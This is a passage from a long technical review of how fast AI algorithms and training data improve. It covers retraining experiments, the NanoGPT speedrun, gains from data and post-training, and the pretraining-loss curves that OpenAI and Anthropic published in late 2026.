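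*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion. It calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scales, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at large scale but helps little or even hurts at small scale. The group used results from earlier papers to estimate the compute-equivalent gain of seven advances, then tested five of them by training small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

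| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | | |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | | |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
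| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three combined | | | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, which reduces computation on long passages. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a trained model is running. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic but moves less data, so it saves time without reducing FLOP. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which counts as a gain in utilisation rather than in A.

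The published results attribute most of the gain to the compute-dependent group. Multiplying the estimates within each group and taking logarithms gives that group 86 to 89 per cent of the total, close to Gundlach and colleagues' share for their two large changes. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay about the same research for Epoch AI's newsletter, puts the group's share at perhaps 99 per cent without using a logarithmic scale. These estimates are rough. For example, the lower figure for the transformer compares the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP it needed for a translation task with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best rival.

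The retraining results support the classification less well than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. As model size increased, the two compute-dependent methods improved but never beat the baseline in reported gain, and the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half. The two model sizes are also close together, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas full training of the standard model takes about 600,000. The data are also inconsistent. At the larger size, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which under the paper's definition means a gain of at least 1, yet the paper reports gains below 1.

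### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Each record-setting run builds on the code of the previous one. The fastest runs use roughly a billionth of the compute that trained Grok 4, but the public documentation of which ideas worked and when is far better for the speedrun than for frontier training.

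The 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the records by where each idea came from, with help from Claude. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software contributed 6.7×, adaptations of earlier work 3.0×, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6×. METR also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as moving to a newly released software library, accounted for about 21× of the 31×.

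A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing research. The first 20 records mostly applied techniques that researchers elsewhere already knew, and only one introduced an invention, an optimiser called Muon. From January 2025, a third of the records introduced inventions. Between then and April 2026, training time fell by 57 per cent, a speedup of about 2× a year.

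*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the speedrun contest as a compressed replay of progress since GPT-2 was released in 2019, so it spreads the gain over seven years. That gives 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed, nearly all of it from using fewer FLOP rather than running the chips more efficiently. This is close to the 1.58× from the retraining experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but partly by luck, since the two estimates differ over the years they both cover. For 2019 to 2023, the retraining experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.8×.

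### The labour behind a 1 per cent improvement

In July 2026, METR estimated the labour cost of the contestants' progress. It interviewed two people who had set 25 of the first 82 records between them. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. On the adjusted estimates, a 1 per cent improvement has taken about 16 hours since January 2025. At $150 an hour, METR rounds this to $2,500.

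At that price, doubling the training speed costs about $170,000 in labour. All the work up to April 2026 took roughly 1,650 hours, or $250,000 of labour. Before January 2025, when contestants could borrow known techniques, a 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200.

The true cost could be much higher. The estimate excludes the research behind borrowed ideas, and one of the two contestants reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion that METR did not assign to any record. The AI model's estimates agreed only weakly with the contestants' own. Computing costs were small by comparison, at $3,000 to $4,000 per contestant across all their records.

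METR is more confident that contestants needed about the same effort for each 1 per cent improvement as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Chipmakers, by contrast, have needed ever more researchers to keep transistor counts doubling. However, METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a gain larger than twofold.

METR also gave AI agents up to $10,000 each, including computing costs, to improve the record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 found a real gain of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The apparent gains from two older models vanished when METR repeated the measurements, because training times vary from run to run. Stronger models have come out since.

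### Improvements that small experiments miss

Some speedrun gains carry over to larger models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, both large Chinese models, used the Muon optimizer. Speedrun methods also gave only slightly smaller gains when contestants tried them on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Other gains come from tricks for one model size, such as a finely tuned learning rate, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some are unlikely to scale.

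A change can also hurt in a small experiment but help at larger scale, or the reverse. Sparse attention made Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model worse, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small scale but hurt with enough compute. Frontier training requires methods for dividing a model among thousands of chips, but those methods have no value in a run that fits on eight. Reinforcement learning is hard to test on small models for a different reason, which is that a model too small to succeed at a task has nothing to learn from.

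Researchers who test ideas only at small scale may therefore throw away the best ones. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from a series of small runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" test at a leading company might use hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40 per cent utilisation do about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 100,000 times as much as the largest run in the MIT experiments.

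## Gains from better data and from post-training

The retraining experiments on transformers and LSTMs left out the gains from better data and from post-training. In small experiments, six years of improvements in public datasets cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs and training settings. Post-training methods have typically been worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute on the tests they suit, and much less on other tests.

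### The argument that most progress is in data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from data. Developers filter out poor text, adjust the mix of sources and use models to write synthetic text. They also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers. For reinforcement learning, they commission copies of websites and other software in which models can practise. Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI companies.

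Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all the difference to Qwen3's training data, which contains a lot of maths, code and multiple-choice questions like those in the benchmarks. But Qwen3's dataset is also much bigger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of more compute. Millidge calls the evidence informal and proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from both years, with the same compute, as a cleaner test.

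In an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho finds the argument plausible. AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by improvements that pay off only at larger scale. Ho isn't fully convinced, because progress still appears very fast in studies meant to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

### Old and new models on old and new data

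*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment much like the one Millidge proposed. The experimenters chose one public model recipe (a design with its training settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained the combinations from scratch with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (pages that a trained classifier picked as the most useful from a scrape of the whole web). They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

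| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving in compute | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

The combined saving, calculated from the yearly rate, is only a third of the 44-fold saving that the separate savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would give if they multiplied. The two gains therefore overlap, and any exact division of credit between them is doubtful.

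The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests contain little such material. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text without running out of capacity. The newer recipes include changes that keep very large training runs stable, but these hardly help a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiments excluded synthetic and expert-written data, so AI companies' gains from data could be larger.

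### Filtering data for a fixed model

Developers have run simpler comparisons with larger models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean language model, compares two training runs of the same 10-billion-parameter design, each on 300 billion tokens, with data chosen by the developers' old method in one and their new method in the other. The new data gave better results on every group of benchmarks. Scores rose by 0.216 for code in English and 0.204 for maths in Korean, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) tests rules for cleaning web text that an AI system developed. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of cleaned text did better than one trained on the same amount of raw text, and its lead grew during training.

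Neither group estimated how much extra compute the worse data would have needed. Using one training recipe for every dataset can also favour some of them. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) tuned its recipe on two datasets and applied it unchanged to the others, and warns that a different recipe could change the ranking.

Some gains from data also fade. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data choices that improve the best result a model can reach from those that only get it there sooner. In the paper's theory and experiments, gains lasted only when there was a mismatch between the original training data and the target task. Otherwise, they tended to shrink as training continued. In one case without a mismatch, an equal mix of seven kinds of text gave a perplexity of 19.71, while five methods for finding a better mix gave 19.66 to 20.17, with a margin of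 error of about 0.15.

This may explain why cleaned web text can keep its lead on benchmarks, since raw web pages don't look much like exam questions. It also means part of the progress in data consists of making the training text more like benchmark questions.

### Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia

A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared three fairly similar model families: DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, and Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023. According to the commenter, none of their developers used distillation or data aimed at benchmarks. Yet Gopher reached the same score as the other two on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of a passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute. DeepMind had also followed the older, less efficient scaling rule, which should have put Gopher at a disadvantage.

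The commenter took this as evidence that methods other than distillation and synthetic data can save a lot of compute, but found no technique in DeepMind's paper that would obviously explain the gap. Byrnes replied that the training text might explain it. Gopher's dataset had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the Pile, which was used to train the other two families. It also had far more news. DeepMind may also have tuned its training better. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and because the oldest family was the most efficient, the gap reflects a difference between developers rather than progress over time.

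### Byrnes's five sources of progress

Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models and asked readers for corrections, divides progress since 2018 into five kinds.

| Source | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Better optimisers, mixture of experts | Probably under 10× in total, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer inputs | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but no figure |
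| Tuning for particular hardware | FlashAttention, shorter number formats | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert answers, synthetic text, distillation | Important, but no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Hard to express as efficiency |

On this view, learning algorithms improve by only about 30 per cent a year. Byrnes therefore doubts two well-known estimates of much faster progress. One is Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Citing the retraining experiments, Byrnes attributes much of this gain to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. Byrnes thinks better data does not explain the fast rate either, because the estimate is based on loss on fixed texts, and data aimed at benchmarks reduces that loss only slightly.

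The other estimate is a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Over seven years that would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes does not find credible. Byrnes suspects the estimate double-counts the work of keeping utilisation steady. If utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent in a bigger cluster and engineers bring it back to 60, the company may record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, while outsiders count the same gain as growth in compute.

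But Amodei gave 4× only as the current rate, and cited an estimate of 1.68× from 2020. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68× to 4× over the seven years, the total would be about 800-fold. Byrnes thinks a total much below 3,000-fold is too charitable a reading, because Amodei also described occasional single improvements of about 10×.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for training small language models. A model trained with it for $73 matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes splits this roughly 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from learning algorithms and 2.5× from tuning for the hardware. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9× a year. The split is a guess, but its factors for data and learning algorithms are not far from the 12.0×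 and 3.7× measured in the later experiments.

The commenter who raised Gopher gave the strongest reply, a list of 15 techniques from DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's recent models that the retraining experiments had not tested. One of them, the Muon optimiser, is worth about 2× by itself. One of the researchers behind the experiments answered that such techniques fell outside the period they had studied. After the comments, Byrnes raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10×. Most of the techniques were listed without a measured gain, so the total is likely higher, but the list doesn't show by how much.

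Another commenter objected to separating data from algorithms at all. Synthetic text is the output of an algorithm, and practice tasks for reinforcement learning would be useless without a method for learning from them. This is also a serious problem for Millidge's argument, because the newest kinds of data are the most closely tied to new algorithms.

### Converting post-training gains into compute

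Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared methods that improve a model after its initial training. They counted prompts and tools as well as further training. To put the methods on one scale, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement added.
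3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would reach the second result without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no new experiments and often could establish only a minimum gain. For example, Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger one needed about 9 times as much training compute. Prompting the smaller one to reason step by step helped more on a set of school maths problems than moving to the larger one, so the gain was at least 9×.

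| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20× on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompts to reason step by step | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26× on maths | 0.05% | 200× |
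| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5× on science, over 67× on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, a single improvement typically gives a gain of 5× to 30× on relevant benchmarks. This is not a yearly rate, and Davidson and colleagues expect several improvements together to give less than the product of their separate gains.

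The measure can give misleadingly large figures on tests where extra training barely helps, because even a modest improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. On a hard maths benchmark, one extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million× from combining cleaned data with taking the most common of many answers. Researchers also tend to publish results on tests where their method does well. Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which exaggerated the benefit of step-by-step prompts. When Davidson and colleagues repeated that calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller.

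### Early reasoning models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated the resulting gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model.

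On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about 9× the training compute. Training o1 probably took less than 20 per cent more compute than training GPT-4o. Across GPQA Diamond and two maths benchmarks, the gains for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models centred on the equivalent of roughly 10× the training compute, but individual estimates ranged from about 1× to 100×.

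The estimates require guesses about which models share a starting point. For Anthropic, Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, they could also estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from reasoning for longer. Each contributed about half on a logarithmic scale, which for a 10× gain is a little over 3× each.

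### How reinforcement-learning methods change the scaling curve

A single compute-equivalent gain describes reinforcement learning poorly, because some methods change the best result that training can reach. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model that practised maths problems. They fitted the results with the curve

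R = R₀ + (M − R₀) ÷ (1 + (H ÷ C)^B)

where R is the model's success rate on new problems after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is its success rate at the start. M is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute, H is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A method that halves H reaches every result with half the compute, a constant gain of 2×. If a method changes B, the proportion of compute it saves depends on how much compute is used. A method that raises M makes it possible to reach results that were previously out of reach at any amount of compute. For example, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final calculation raised M from 0.52 to 0.61. The old method could never reach a success rate of 0.55, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is infinite.

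Khatri and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested, such as keeping chips busy while the model writes its attempts, mainly affected efficiency. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on performance. Some methods that performed best with little compute were worse than others with a lot.

The effects also depend on the other methods in use. Once Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, removing the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still hurt a larger one. For the combined recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the result at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how reliable such predictions are depends on the training problems and the subject of the test.

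### Compute spent on each answer

Training compute excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, which has grown greatly with reasoning. According to Ho and Berg, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so an answer could take 20 to 60 times as many tokens. If researchers compare only scores and training compute, they count the whole improvement as a rise in A, even though part of it comes from using more compute per answer.

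How much this matters depends on how often people use the model. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so if a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, running it has used as much compute as training it once it has processed 45 trillion. It reaches that point after 90 billion answers of 500 tokens, or 3 billion answers of 15,000 tokens. The extra compute for a single hard problem is trivial next to the training run, but for a popular service it can exceed the compute used in training.

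A fairer comparison would hold the compute per answer constant, or report a separate gain for each level of compute. Published estimates of A rarely do either.

### Gains on benchmarks that training targets

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in maths and programming, and these subjects also dominate many benchmarks. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Gains were very small in creative writing and in guessing where someone took a photograph.

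The same pattern appears in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in maths and programming, but not on a fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

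Cheng and colleagues tested more directly whether gains carry over to other tasks. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming, but not its performance on all other tasks. Training also often raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt while lowering the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In those cases the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some of the rarer approaches that harder problems require.

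Familiarity with a test can raise scores too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses train-before-test, a remedy in which researchers train every model on the task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from earlier practice. On reasoning tasks, the ranking then depends heavily on the training examples, so the paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

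Ho thinks benchmark targeting should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models generalise to some extent. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the correction could vary widely between models and tasks. A tenfold gain on competition maths is therefore weak evidence of a tenfold gain in work that is hard to check.

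## Figures released from inside AI companies

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, and METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Until then, outside researchers had worked mainly from estimates of training compute and scores on public benchmarks. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, and Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Neither figure converts directly into a growth rate for effective compute, and the companies have kept secret most of the evidence that could explain them.

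### Estimates before 2026

People inside AI companies used to give only rough estimates. The best known is Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency improves about 4× a year. With training compute growing 5× a year, effective compute would grow 20× a year. Amodei could see results that outsiders couldn't, but he gave no data that anyone could check.

In March 2025 Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (note reproduced in Willison, 2025). An H100 delivers about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar of hardware at 40 per cent utilisation, so $30 million would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 used two years earlier.

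### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss figures on 22 November 2026. He wanted AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and to agree on limits based partly on it. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens in the test set. Reversing the calculation gives a typical probability for the correct token, which is 37 per cent at GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 and 40 per cent at GPT-4's loss of about 0.91.

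By late 2026 OpenAI's models had reached losses below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another. That model typically gives the correct token a probability of 47 per cent, so the change since GPT-4 looks modest by this measure. OpenAI stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

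Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two connected straight lines to the published losses, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The fit was best with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and about 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

The earlier rate is an average over very uneven progress. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The much larger GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss of 0.876. Steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

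The size of the acceleration therefore depends on the period used for comparison. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or about 0.06 a year. The pace since February is less than three times that average.

### Is the shape of the curve real?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One of his concerns is that OpenAI used code as the test. AI companies have emphasised code more in training, so a newer model could predict code much better without improving as much on other text.

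Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured them on web text, code and a mixture of other material, using only text that had appeared after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and each predicted benchmark scores about equally well. This makes the choice of code less worrying, but it doesn't rule out Ord's explanation, because OpenAI may have changed its training data in 2026 more than the developers of those 19 models did.

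A change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser, and GPT-4o used another with a larger vocabulary. If a tokeniser cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises. If the new tokeniser produced 3 per cent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.94 instead of 0.91, a larger difference than the one between GPT-4 and o3.

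It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it didn't, its models improved more in 2024 than the flat part of the curve suggests. But the switch came two years before the steep fall, so it can't explain that fall by itself.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, according to Mowshowitz, who still doubts that the shape is an artefact. A small test set makes the losses less precise, but random error would be unlikely to make one new model after another look better. The total fall in loss since GPT-5.2 is also several times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

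### Why loss began to fall faster

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI says in a footnote that the acceleration came mainly from long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly from automation. OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki expects AI to have a larger effect later, and thinks AI-driven research could bring a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

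In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that a backlog explains most of the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, enough time for another large training run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved the explanation, but criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

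The timing is consistent with OpenAI's supply of GPUs. At the start of 2025 the company had about 500,000, according to an Epoch AI analyst quoted by Transformer, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied roughly half of them for three months. By the end of that year it had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. Post-training was also the cheaper way to improve models during that time, which gave OpenAI a reason to delay larger pretraining runs.

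If OpenAI was working through a backlog, loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the stored improvements and spare chips. If AI systems are now producing improvements at a higher rate, the steep fall should continue. Nine months of data are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Readers also can't use OpenAI's figures to divide the gain between compute and algorithms, because the company didn't publish each model's training compute. Raschka wished for the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. The curve reflects the growth of effective compute in pretraining, E, but gives no separate value for A.

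### Converting loss into effective compute

Even E is hard to recover from the loss. If loss follows the simple scaling law L = k × E^(−b), then a fall from L₁ to L₂ corresponds to a growth in effective compute of

E₂ ÷ E₁ = (L₁ ÷ L₂)^(1/b)

OpenAI hasn't published a value for b, so the table shows the results for two plausible ones. The last two rows start from a loss of 0.90, about where OpenAI's models were at the end of 2025, and apply METR's two rates for a year.

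| Fall in loss | Growth in E if b = 0.05 | Growth in E if b = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | 5.4× | 2.3× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (0.91 to 0.876) | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | 37× | 6.1× |
| One year at the rate before February 2026 | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| One year at the rate since then | 45× | 6.7× |

Halving the exponent squares the implied growth factor. The recent rate could therefore mean that effective compute is growing 6.7× a year, which is slower than most estimates for earlier years, or 45× a year, which is much faster.

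The relative acceleration is more certain because the exponent b cancels out. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute has grown 7.7 times as fast since the break as before it. This is slightly higher than METR's 7.1 because the same absolute fall in loss is a larger proportion of a lower loss.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check on the exponents. GPT-4 trained on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times that, so compute alone should have raised E tenfold, but the table gives only 1.5× or 2.1×. To match a tenfold increase, b would have to be about 0.017, or lower if OpenAI's methods had also improved. With that exponent, a year at the recent rate would multiply effective compute by about 100,000, which isn't credible.

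So the simple formula can't describe all of OpenAI's models with one exponent. The change of tokeniser may have hidden some of GPT-4.5's improvement, and the estimate of its compute could be too high. Changes in the training data may also have made the 2026 models much better at code in particular.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI doesn't know the floor for this test set, which is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. According to the company's list of the measure's weaknesses in Mint's *Explained*, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If the floor were 0.5, only the part of the loss above 0.5 would follow the power law. A fall from 0.90 to 0.744, which is one year at the recent rate, would reduce that part from 0.40 to 0.244. With an exponent of 0.10, effective compute would grow 140× instead of 6.7×.

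OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a scaling law for its own test set. It would have to train a series of models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, then report the loss of each. It probably has such results already, since developers use them to plan large runs, but competitors could learn a good deal about its methods from them.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

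Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the researchers who first worked out scaling laws for language models, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Loss depends on the test text and the tokeniser, so the two companies' curves can't show whose models are better.

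Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. To show how much this omission matters, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

Anthropic built its index, AECI, by adapting the code for Epoch AI's index and adding its own benchmarks. AECI uses scores from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked and AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. o1 scores nearly the same on the two indexes, at 142.5 and 142.7, while o3 scores 149 on AECI and 147 on the public index.

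The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on AECI. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its successor 3.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, respectively.

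A loss-based estimate of effective compute would therefore show almost no progress at OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3, although its models improved rapidly in that period. The sevenfold acceleration is also less dramatic than it sounds, because capabilities were already improving before pretraining sped up. The best scores on the public index have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat for most of 2025.

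Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much progress isn't reflected in loss, fitting an equation that predicts a model's score on the public index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress happened without a fall in loss. That share is a rough estimate, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent, because it is based on only 19 models, and Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to closed models.

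Kaplan also worries that developers could manipulate loss if it became the basis for a limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable. The curves published so far are less likely to have been manipulated, because no limit existed when the companies trained the models.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

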